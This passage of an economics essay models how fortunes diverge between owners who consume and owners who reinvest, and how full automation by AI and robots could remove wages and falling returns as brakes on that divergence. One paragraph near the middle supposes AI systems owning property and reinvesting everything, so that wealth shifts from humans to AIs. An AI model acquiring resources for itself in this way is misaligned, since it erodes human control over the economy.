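When m is small, the square root of this is close to 1 + m − v²/2. The variance of the return is v², so

typical growth ≈ average return − half the variance

In the example, half of 0.30² is 0.045, and the formula gives 5.5 percent, close to the true 5.8.

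In the Swedish data, the returns of individual households in the top 0.01 percent had a volatility of 27.5 percent a year from risks specific to their own assets, mostly stakes in particular companies. Volatility lowers a typical household's compound growth by about half the variance, which is 3.8 points a year for these households and about a quarter of a point for households in the middle, whose volatility was 6 to 8 percent. The top households' advantage of around 3.5 points in average return therefore almost disappears for the typical family among them, even before counting their extra market risk.

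The group as a whole still earns the higher average, because one family's bad luck does not reduce another family's gains. A few families do extremely well and raise the group's return. Norwegian private companies had an average return of 10.4 percent but a median of only 0.5 percent. An article on the Swedish research at the economics site VoxEU estimates that if households kept their returns, the top 0.01 percent's share of wealth would grow by 4.5 percent a year. At that rate the share would double in about 16 years, though many of the families in the group would be different by then.

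A reinvestor who bets on one company may therefore gain ground very slowly. With an average return of 10 percent and a volatility of 27.5 percent, its wealth typically compounds at 6.5 percent. Against a consumer who earns a steady 10 percent and spends half of it, the reinvestor would need 308 years to reduce the consumer's share of their combined wealth from 90 to 10 percent, compared with 94 years if it also earned a steady 10 percent. A competent AI manager would avoid most of this penalty by spreading the money over many companies.

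### What brings large fortunes down

In 1980 the average American family in the top 0.01 percent had half as much wealth, after inflation, as its counterpart in 1929. The average did not regain its 1929 level until 1988, and then it grew by 7.8 percent a year. Saez and Zucman think the most likely cause of the decline was the New Deal, which brought steeper taxes on income and estates and tighter financial regulation. During the Depression, companies also kept paying dividends while making little or no profit, so their owners were running down capital.

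During the recovery, from 1978 to 2012, the top 0.01 percent's share of American wealth rose from 2.2 to 11.2 percent. By the share formula, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grew about 5.2 percent a year. At that rate, everyone else's share would take 87 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent. As a check, Saez and Zucman assumed a higher interest rate for the richest families, which lowers the 2012 share to 9.2 percent and lengthens the fall to 99 years. Wealth in a real economy with single-digit returns has thus diverged about as fast as in the worked example with a 10 percent return. But wages, tax changes and newly founded companies contributed to that divergence, and differences in spending alone would probably have caused a slower one.

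These figures track rank, and a family can fall in rank without getting poorer. If the entry threshold for a rich list rises by 7.8 percent a year, a family that starts with twice the threshold and grows its wealth by 4 percent a year drops off the list after 19 years, with more than double its original wealth. Turnover on rich lists is therefore poor evidence that heirs squander fortunes, because it also reflects how fast new fortunes arise. In Norway, 21 percent of business owners in the bottom tenth by wealth reached the top tenth within 11 years, compared with 7 percent of other people there.

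Several causes of decline have quite different effects on the wealth share of consumers as a group:

- **Division among heirs** halves each fortune when two children inherit, but the family still owns the same total. It does add households. If each heir spends the same fixed sum as the parent did, the family's spending doubles every thirty years, or grows by about 2.3 percent a year. For an owner who starts by spending 4 percent of its wealth, this lowers its final relative position from 60 to 48 percent at a return of 10 percent, but only from 87 to 86 percent at a return of 30.
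- **Taxes** move wealth to the state, which may spend it or invest it. Norway taxed wealth above a threshold at around 1 percent a year. If only one of two otherwise identical owners paid 1 percent, that owner would take more than 400 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent.
- **Gifts** to a foundation put the money under the 5 percent payout rule, so the foundation has to earn about 10.5 percent to keep pace with a reinvestor who earns 5.
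- **Bad bets** can ruin a family quickly. Bach and colleagues estimate that average returns over a whole generation differ between families in the top 0.01 percent with a standard deviation of 7.7 points a year. Take two equally rich families, one a standard deviation above an average of 5 percent and the other a standard deviation below. After thirty years, one has about 80 times as much as the other.

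An 80-fold change in relative wealth is almost exactly enough to reduce a share from 90 to 10 percent. At the very top, differences in investment results can therefore shift shares as much in one generation as spending half of a 10 percent return does in three. So the history of a few famous families who lost everything is weak evidence of how much consumption cost them, unless it also records what they owned.

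### From measured gaps to explosive returns

The table applies the measured gaps at three rates of return. In the first three rows, both owners earn the return shown. In the last two, both reinvest everything, and the owner with the lower return earns the return shown. The fixed gap of 3.5 percentage points and the ratio of 1.75 are two ways to apply the Swedish difference in returns between the top 0.01 percent and the middle.

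| Gap between the owners | Years to fall from 90% to 10%, at 10% | At 30% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvesting 51% of income, against 100% | 96 | 37 | 16 |
| Reinvesting 22.5% of income, against 100% | 60 | 22 | 9 |
| Reinvesting 3% of income, against 22.5% | 228 | 78 | 25 |
| Returns 3.5 points apart | 140 | 165 | 253 |
| Returns in a ratio of 1.75 to 1 | 67 | 28 | 14 |

The columns for 30 and 100 percent returns assume that owners would keep the habits they formed at low returns. The planning formula in the previous section gives reason to doubt this. An owner who saves half of a 7 percent return might save 88 percent of a 30 percent return if impatience explains its spending, but still only half if curvature explains it.

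Measured saving also comes partly out of wages. In 2012 the wealthiest 0.1 percent of American families had labour incomes 31 times the average, so some of them could live on their pay and reinvest everything their capital earned. The bottom 90 percent received most of the country's income but owned less than a quarter of its wealth, so their 3 percent saving rate is little evidence of how much of their returns on capital they would save if they had no other income.

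The reasons for saving may change too. Dynan and colleagues found that differences in patience alone could not explain why the rich save more. Their evidence better supported explanations based on worries about future income and medical bills, and on the wish to leave something to heirs. The wish to leave an inheritance has no obvious limit, but an owner whose wealth grows a thousandfold does not need a thousand times the reserve for medical bills, so owners who save for that reason might save a smaller fraction at high returns.

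Some owners have already earned more than 30 percent in a year. In Norway, the top tenth of returns on private companies, weighted by value, were above 36 percent. An owner who has one such year may save most of the gain in case the next is worse, but might spend far more freely if the same return came every year.

It is also unclear whether the gaps between owners' returns would stay fixed or widen as returns rise. An extra fee of 1 percent of assets takes a fifth of a 5 percent return but only a hundredth of a 100 percent return. Other gaps may grow with the return. In Best and Dogra's model, an owner who manages capital badly gets only a fraction of what it could earn, so the loss in percentage points rises with returns. At a return of 100 percent, the same Swedish evidence implies a fall lasting 253 years if the gap stays fixed and 14 years if it grows with the return (last two rows of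 the table).

The forces that break up fortunes may carry over least well to explosive growth, because many of them, such as death, don't speed up when the economy does. In *Uneven Growth*, a model of how automation affects inequality, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2020) assume that deaths, estate taxes and other interruptions end 3.85 percent of fortunes each year. They chose this rate to match how total saving responds to returns, rather than observing it in families. It implies that a fortune lasts 26 years on average. In that time, a fortune growing 2.5 percent a year would nearly double, while one growing 15 percent a year would multiply 38-fold. Unless inheritance, taxes and wars also began to break up fortunes sooner, each fortune would grow far larger before it ended.

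## Wages and falling returns as brakes, and what automation does to them

A fortune reinvested at 5 percent a year for two hundred years would multiply about 17,000-fold. No family has managed this, partly because of heirs, taxes and wars. Another reason is that machines have needed people to run them, so owners who accumulated capital lowered their own returns and raised other people's wages.

### More machines for the same workers

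In an example economy, 100 workers and machines worth 300 produce 100 a year. The workers receive 67 and the machines' owners 33, a return of 11.1 percent before depreciation. Reinvestors then double the machines to 600, while the number of workers stays the same. Who gains depends on how easily machines can replace workers.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the example of wages rising 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they used only 5 percent more, it would be 0.5. Using the standard formula for a constant elasticity, doubling the machines has these effects:

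| Elasticity | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Return before depreciation | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 100 | 67 | 33 | 11.1% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 96 | 24 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 126 | 84 | 42 | 7.0% | 33% |
| 2 | 130 | 76 | 54 | 8.9% | 41% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 133 | 67 | 67 | 11.1% | 50% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of machines reduces the total amount owners earn from them and raises wages by 44 percent, even though the workers saved nothing. Output is 150 × K / (K + 150), where K is the value of the machines, so it can't pass 150 however many there are.

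The threshold is an elasticity of 1 because adding machines lowers the return on each one but gives owners more of them. Doubling the machines per worker divides the return, relative to the wage, by 2 raised to the power 1/elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, this relative return falls by a factor of four, so owners' income halves relative to wages even with twice as many machines. At 1, the relative return halves, which exactly offsets the doubling. Above 1, it falls by less than half, so capital takes a growing share of income.

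Depreciation then stops accumulation. If machines lose 4 percent of their value a year, an economy with 600 of them has to spend 24 a year on replacements. At an elasticity of 0.5, that is the owners' entire income. The return after depreciation is zero, so even a reinvestor who consumes nothing can't add to their capital. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, made a similar argument against Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit. In his model, people keep adding to capital even after growth has stopped. Krusell and Smith showed that this would eventually take all national output, which no standard theory of saving allows.

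Piketty's argument also needed an elasticity above one, and most of the evidence puts it below one. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and put the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Those estimates averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and two weaknesses of method.

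Even an elasticity slightly above one might not have been enough to support Piketty's argument. *The Piketty Transition* compares a growing economy with a stagnant one in which capitalists accumulate more wealth. The stagnant economy was more unequal only when the elasticity was considerably greater than one, because otherwise the rise in wages outweighed the extra wealth.

So the brake was real, and probably strong. But the estimates come from decades when a new machine nearly always needed an operator, so we can infer little from them about machines that don't need one.

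### Patient households still end up with the capital

Falling returns protect wages much better than they protect the wealth of people who save less. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) confirmed Ramsey's conjecture for an economy that has settled down and stopped growing, where everyone except the most patient household ends up living entirely on wages.

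Falling returns cause less patient households to lose ground. Capital accumulates until its return has fallen to the impatience of the most patient household, say 3 percent a year. A household with an impatience of 4 percent considers that return too small a reward for waiting, so it spends a little of its capital every year.

It does this slowly. The conditions for the best plan in Mitra and Sorger imply that, at a curvature of 1, this household's consumption falls by 1 percent a year until it equals its wages. If it starts with capital worth ten years' pay, it runs out after about 51 years. If it starts with a hundred years' pay, it takes about 167. With an impatience of 5 percent and a return of 1 percent, ten years' pay would last only 20 years. (All these times assume that the return has already settled, which can itself take decades.)

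The household can run its capital down to zero because its wages will still buy food next year. An owner who lives on capital alone has to keep some. The theorem also depends somewhat on treating time as continuous, as Mitra and Sorger's proof does. In versions where time moves in steps, other economists have found cycles and even chaos, with less patient households sometimes owning capital again.

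### A floor made of wages

Many real households do not plan like this. They save some of their pay out of habit or caution, which puts a floor under their share of wealth.

Suppose consumers earn all the wages and save a tenth of everything they receive, while reinvestors live off nothing and save it all. Technology raises output by 3 percent a year. As long as the return is above 3 percent, the reinvestors' capital grows faster than output, which pushes the return down. It stops falling at 3 percent, where the reinvestors grow no faster than anyone else. Wages also grow by 3 percent a year, and the savings from them keep the consumers' wealth growing at the same rate. Their share then stays at

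consumers' share of wealth = s / (1 − s) × (wages' share of income) / (capital's share of income)

When wages are two-thirds of income, the consumers' share of capital comes to 22 percent. As a check, if income after depreciation is 100, capital earns 33, so at a 3 percent return it is worth 1,111, of which the consumers own 247. They receive 67 in wages and 7.4 in returns. Saving a tenth of that total adds 7.4, or 3 percent, to their 247.

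A household that starts with nothing eventually climbs to the same level. The formula includes neither the growth rate nor the starting point. If the reinvestors saved only half of their income, roughly as the richest Americans do, the consumers' floor would be 50 percent instead of 22 percent.

What does appear is the share of income that goes to wages:

| Wages' share of income | Floor if consumers save 10% | Floor if consumers save 20% |
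|---|---|---|
| 67% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% |
| 30% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The floor drops sharply well before wages disappear. For a consumer who saves a tenth, it falls by three-quarters as wages fall from two-thirds of income to a third.

### What happens when machines can do all the work

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the same brake. They agree with Piketty's critics that accumulation has corrected itself in the past, because extra capital adds little without more workers to use it, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. They think advanced AI and robotics will end this.

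Once machines can do everything a worker can, an extra machine no longer needs a worker to be productive, so returns stop falling as machines are added, as in the last row of the first table. The number of machines can keep growing faster than the number of people, so capital's share of income approaches one. From then on, nearly all income comes from capital, and neither wages nor falling returns slow the compounding of differences in saving.

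Automation would also remove several other ways of catching up. Young people now build wealth by saving from their pay, and poor countries grow quickly by giving machines to workers who lack them. Neither works if labour is no longer scarce. Founders' new fortunes now dilute old ones, but Trammell and Patel expect that to end when entrepreneurs are themselves capital that somebody owns. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would have nothing to save from.

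Under their definition of full automation, people may still work, and may earn very high wages, provided that every good has a machine-made version or a close substitute and that capital is abundant. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, which can be well above zero. Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because computing power grows and the workforce doesn't.

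The example shows how quickly this could happen. With perfect substitutes, wages stay at 67 while owners' income rises in step with the machines. After a hundredfold increase in machines, owners receive 3,333 and wages are 2 percent of income. That takes 48 years if capital grows by 10 percent a year, 18 years at 30 percent and less than 7 at 100 percent. (The faster rates would need more productive machines than the ones in the example, and those would shrink the wage share sooner.)

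Without wages, the consumers' share of wealth, which had been holding steady at 22 percent, falls along the S-curve again. If they still save a tenth of their income, their share drops from 22 to 2 percent in about 31 years at a return of 10 percent, 11 years at 30 percent and just over 4 years at 100 percent. In *Wealth Distribution, Elasticity of Substitution and Piketty*, Zamparelli (2017) proves the general result that capitalists' share of wealth tends to one if they save more than workers and the elasticity of substitution is high enough for capital to sustain growth by itself.

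In absolute terms, though, moderately impatient owners do better when returns don't fall. As the economist Takashi Hayashi notes, a constant interest rate splits households into those whose wealth shrinks towards zero and those whose wealth grows without limit. At a constant return of 30 percent, almost everyone is patient enough for their wealth to grow, whereas falling returns would leave most of these people with no capital.

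### Whether returns would stay high enough

Albrecht mainly objects that Trammell and Patel jump from a rising capital share to a share of 100 percent. Capital can grow without limit, he points out, only if its return before depreciation always exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers need for waiting. He also thinks that this threshold would rise, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, machines have to yield more than 33 percent, however many of them there already are. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

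An elasticity of substitution between machines and labor above one doesn't guarantee that accumulation alone can sustain growth. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return before depreciation never drops below 3.7 percent, but growth through accumulation alone would still stop because the machines depreciate by 4 percent a year.

The objection is more about whether explosive growth happens than about how it would change shares. If machines depreciate by 30 percent a year, an economy whose capital grows by 30 percent a year needs machines that produce at least 60 percent of their own value annually, which is well above Albrecht's hurdle. The returns in the share formula are also already net of depreciation. And when a chip loses value through obsolescence, it is because a better one is available for the same money, which an owner who reinvests can buy.

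Zvi Mowshowitz replied more bluntly in *Dos Capital*, wondering why anyone would ask how well capital substitutes for labour in a world where it has already replaced labour completely. That dismisses the transition too quickly. It could be long, and Albrecht's analysis may well be the better guide to it. But even if the process stalled where Albrecht suggests, with capital's share at 70 to 80 percent, a consumer who saves a tenth would have a floor of only 3 to 5 percent of all wealth.

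Returns might also collapse for lack of customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas works through a case where labour's share drops from 60 to 5 percent and income moves from workers, who spend 90 cents of an extra dollar, to owners, who spend 20 cents. Output falls by almost half, even though the machines could produce far more. His simplest model assumes that unspent money is not invested, but owners who reinvest use that money to buy machines, which also creates demand. In a version with investment, the slump occurs only if interest rates can't fall far enough to make investing worthwhile. Imas thinks a contraction is unlikely.

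### Who would hold the property

Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from the premises, and calls it "basic math". But he disputes premises that Trammell and Patel mostly leave unstated: that humans keep owning most of the capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it once machines are smarter than they are, and that the law protects property of any size indefinitely. He finds such a world absurd, and expects AIs to end up with the wealth if they are allowed to own any.

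The assumption that machines are perfectly obedient and own nothing rules out AIs that accumulate wealth for themselves. If that assumption failed, human owners in general would lose share to AIs. An AI that owned property and had no wish to consume would reinvest all its income, with no living expenses to cover, and starting with a tiny stake would only delay its gains.

He also expects heavy redistribution if voters keep control of the state, which would change the result. If a flat tax takes a fixed fraction of all returns and the state pays the proceeds to consumers, those payments replace wages. The floor formula then holds at any growth rate, including 100 percent a year, with the tax rate in place of wages' share.

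The floor is low if people spend most of the money. A 20 percent tax on returns, with the proceeds paid to consumers who save a tenth of their income, keeps their share of wealth at about 3 percent. If they saved half, their share would be 25 percent. To restore the 22 percent floor without any change in saving, the tax would have to take two-thirds of all returns.

### Paying for people

Some work may keep its value because a person does it. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that as people get richer they buy more from what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, hospitality and handmade goods. In an experiment he reports, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but 21 percent to that of a print made with AI. He also cites research that attributes over three-quarters of past shifts between sectors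 to rising incomes and the rest to falling prices. He accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, but does not expect it to reach zero.

Trammell takes the idea further before rejecting it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He writes down a person's satisfaction as

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so this person hardly cares about the human touch. Yet if K keeps growing and L doesn't, labour's share of spending rises towards 100 percent. Another doubling of machine-made goods eventually adds almost nothing, while one more concert still adds something.

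He doubts that this will happen because new products keep raising the ceiling, as in his example of the society with only horses. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would one day spend nearly everything on songs. After a thousand years of growth, all wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Trammell also gives the example of Coca-Cola. Only one company can make the original recipe, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

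The time it takes to consume human services also limits demand for them. Someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up whatever machines could offer that evening, and as those alternatives improve, people might turn down the concert even if it were free.

Imas replies that today's very rich spend heavily on handmade things and personal attention. Trammell, commenting on the essay, answers that they are choosing among the goods that exist today. One could not have predicted a modern American's budget from the household accounts of a medieval lord with the same purchasing power. The historical record seems to favour Trammell, but it comes from a period when few people were rich enough to ignore the price of ordinary goods.

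Reinvestors further weaken the case for wages as a brake, because they spend their income on machines and very little on services performed by people, such as concerts. As their share of income grows, the share available for such services shrinks. Trammell observes that two people competing to own the most capital could be enough to drive labour's share to zero.

Spending on people can help consumers as a group, because hiring a violinist who is also a consumer keeps the money inside the group, as buying a beach from another consumer does. Suppose everyone in the group, violinists included, spends half of their income, and half of that spending goes on one another's work. The group then spends only a third of its capital income on machine-made goods and reinvests two-thirds, rather than the half it would reinvest if all its spending went on machine-made goods.

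Consumers who bought more from one another would lose ground about a third more slowly, even if reinvestors never hired anyone. At a return of 10 percent, their share of wealth would fall from 90 to 10 percent in about 143 years instead of 94. At 30 percent the fall would take 55 years instead of 36, and at 100 percent it would take 24 instead of 15.

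## How fast capital could grow, and for how long

The difference between 143 years and 24 years comes entirely from the assumed return. No economy has yet run without workers, so nobody has observed that return. Published estimates of how fast an economy could grow after advanced AI range from 2.5 percent to more than 150 percent a year.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) set the threshold for explosive growth at a 30 percent annual rise in world output. Recent history gave little reason to expect growth that fast, since output per person in the richest countries had grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Over the longer record, though, growth had sped up. World growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

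Davidson argued that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop. AI systems that can work and do research could restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more of them. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. The experts in the best survey he could find expected output per person to grow about 2.1 percent a year, though they had not been asked about AI.

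### How long machines take to copy themselves

More recently, researchers have asked how long a fully automated economy would take to duplicate everything it has. If machines return 40 percent a year, as in the earlier example from Coefficient Giving, and their owners reinvest all of it, the stock of machines grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years. Without workers, the return on capital is also the fastest rate at which capital can grow.

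That example treats all output as alike, but nobody can build a factory out of haircuts. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, therefore worked industry by industry. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, covers 398 industries and requires, for every good, that

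output = amount used up in making other goods + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

In this calculation, nothing is left for consumption, and the mix of industries is the one in which all can grow at the same rate, which is the fastest the economy can sustain. Machinery makes up 17 percent of output in that mix, compared with 1 percent today.

The cost of robots hardly affects how fast capital could grow. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. But a robot in a steelworks also needs the steelworks, which takes much longer to reproduce. The table gives doubling times in months as Binder adds obstacles one by one. "Wartime hours" means round-the-clock shifts with normal stops for maintenance.

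| Obstacles included so far | Today's hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers to replace labour | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption, at a planning owner's rate | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Consumption slows growth more than all the physical obstacles combined, but only for the owners who consume. An owner who reinvests in this economy earns the return before consumption, which is about 80 percent a year at wartime hours and 159 percent if plants never stop. (These are the annual equivalents of the continuous rates Binder reports, 0.59 and 0.95.) His estimated doubling time of roughly a year agrees with earlier work that assumed full automation, including a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group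 Forethought.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also compares two countries of equal size, both able to grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. If the second country had started with 90 percent of their combined wealth, its share would fall to 10 percent in 11 years.

### What could slow the copying

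Metals would limit growth only slightly, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Binder finds that realistic increases in the cost of mining minerals would lower a continuous growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02. Oil is scarcer, and building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of what remains. If the economy switched to solar power and batteries at the costs projected for 2030, its doubling time at wartime hours would rise from 11 months to 18, not counting any delays. With nuclear power, it would rise to 17 months.

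Construction time slows growth more when the economy is growing faster. If the economy doubles every ten or eleven months, an investment in steel that sits in an unfinished factory for two years could have more than doubled elsewhere. On average, materials wait only about half the building time, since they arrive as the work proceeds. An average wait of six months for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 12. An average wait of two years, which implies construction projects of about four years, lengthens it to 17 months. Even then, growth would be far above Davidson's threshold.

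Robot production would also have to expand from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The current supply of precision gears for robot joints would limit production to around 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Binder counts one robot working around the clock as about four workers, so a year's production at the top of that range could replace 40 million of the billions of people who do physical work.

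Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and leave out robots that build more robots. Binder includes these robots but still expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years. This slow start postpones the rapid fall in a consuming owner's share until fast compounding begins.

A more serious objection is that tasks machines can't do would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. In their model, if AI did everything that software now does, and did it infinitely well, American output would rise by less than 2 percent. If AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20 percent.

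In one model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If the whole economy improved as fast as the computer industry has, growth would pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040. It would become explosive before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

Suppose 5 percent of tasks always need people. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, perfectly automating the other 95 percent multiplies output by 20 raised to the power 0.3/0.7, or about 3.6. Binder puts the limit at twentyfold, because workers freed from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. The formula keeps the number of people on the remaining tasks fixed, so if twenty times as many could do them equally well, the two arguments together imply that output could grow about 72-fold. That would allow several very fast doublings before wages slowed growth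 again.

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes a model that also includes bottlenecks but produces much faster growth. The model combines spending on computing power, the automation of tasks and the cost of adjusting investment. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year.

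In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and can exceed 30 percent when it has automated 50 to 70 percent. If investors are cautious and workers can't change tasks, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive only around full automation.

Part of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about how easily one task can substitute for another. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice theirs. But GATE implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and its default run has growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely, so I would put little weight on its dates.

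Most economists expect much slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts and skilled forecasters, between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year. Even if robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people by 2030, the typical economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. AI experts expected 5.3 percent in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

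*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. That doesn't quite fit the survey, because its scenario came close to assuming full automation. Some economists pointed to energy, chips and the years it takes to build power plants. Others recalled that electricity took decades to raise productivity, and a lag that long could last beyond 2050. Binder's calculation is a good response to the first group because it includes energy and building times, but it doesn't address how long firms and governments would take to let machines do everything. If the economists are right, owners will get returns similar to those they get now, and owners who consume will lose ground over generations to those who reinvest.

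### One fast-growing stock in a slow economy

Some capital already grows at the speeds Binder describes. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, when Epoch AI estimates it was roughly sixfold. World output, growing at around 3 percent a year, takes more than twenty years to double.

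The chips have had little effect on that total because they are a small part of it. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4 percent of American output in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that share doubled six more times, it would reach about 90 percent of output. Long before then, either the investment would have to grow more slowly or the rest of the economy would have to grow faster.

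Part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from better designs, and part from investors who bring in money they earned elsewhere, so it does not measure the return on owning chips. The capital of an owner who bought one chip and reinvested only what it earned could have grown much more slowly. Growth can also look much faster when it starts from a small base, as it does with robots. Denain and Rivière found that production of humanoids was doubling every six months, while production of robotic arms, an established business making 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

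### Counting growth instead of years

For an owner who saves a constant fraction of income, the loss depends on how much capital has grown, and it makes no difference how long the growth took. Over any short period, if the reinvestor's wealth grows by 1 percent, the consumer's grows by s percent. The logarithm of the consumer's wealth therefore rises s times as much as the logarithm of the reinvestor's. When fully reinvested wealth has multiplied by the growth factor G, the consumer's has multiplied by Gˢ, and

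relative position = Gˢ / G = G^(s−1)

Neither the return nor the number of years appears. The return can change from year to year, or rise as the whole economy gets larger, so long as both owners earn the same one. (The formula assumes continuous compounding. With yearly compounding at a return of 100 percent, a consumer who saves half keeps 15 percent of its position after hundredfold growth, instead of 10.)

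An owner who saves half of its returns loses 29 percent of its wealth relative to an owner who reinvests everything, each time the reinvesting owner's wealth doubles. It keeps a tenth of its original relative position after the reinvesting owner's wealth grows a hundredfold, and about 1/32,000 after it grows a billionfold. An owner who saves nine-tenths keeps 63 percent after hundredfold growth and about an eighth after billionfold growth.

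Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* uses a similar measure to reassure people who fear being left behind by AI. If the economy grows 100-fold, roughly the scale of the Industrial Revolution, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million for someone who reinvests all the returns. Someone who spent half the returns along the way would have $250,000, a tenth as much.

Consumers who save half fall from 90 to 10 percent of all wealth when G reaches 81², or 6,561. That is just under 13 doublings, or about 15 years if capital doubles every 14 months. For consumers who save nine-tenths, the same drop requires G to reach 81¹⁰, about 12 billion billion.

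How long growth takes still matters to an owner who spends 4 percent of its wealth every year. At a return of 10 percent, hundredfold growth takes 48 years and leaves this owner with 14 percent of the wealth it would have had by reinvesting everything. At a return of 100 percent, it takes less than seven years and leaves the owner with 76 percent. If total growth is limited, this owner is much better off when it happens quickly.

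### How much growth there is to be had

Any limit on total growth also limits the loss, though less tightly than one might think. Reinvestors who start with a tenth of all wealth could multiply it a thousandfold while the total grows only a hundredfold, by ending up with everything. If they start with a fraction f, and the economy can grow M-fold, G stops where

(1 − f) × Gˢ + f × G = M

Minerals set fairly low limits on how far capital could grow with today's methods. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of 5 to 6 billion tonnes in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, which would allow a capital stock seven or eight times as large as today's if each unit of capital contained as much copper as it does now. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and the crust holds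 far more of it. Known iron ore would last more than 300 years at the present rate of mining, but only about eight if mining doubled every year.

Energy is harder to replace. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, and people use around 20, so capturing all of it would allow energy use to grow roughly 9,000-fold. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy hits the Earth. Capturing the Sun's total output would allow about 20 trillion times present use. These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because nobody would cover every field and ocean with solar panels, while better technology could get more output from each unit of energy. Astral Codex Ten takes millionfold growth as the scale of settling the solar system, far below the limit set by the Sun's total output.

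The table shows the equation's solutions for consumers who start with 90 percent of all wealth. The calculation assumes that output and wealth grow at the same rate as energy use, and that new resources go to owners in proportion to what they invest rather than to whoever seizes them first.

| Total growth | Share left if consumers save 50% | If they save 75% | If they save 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
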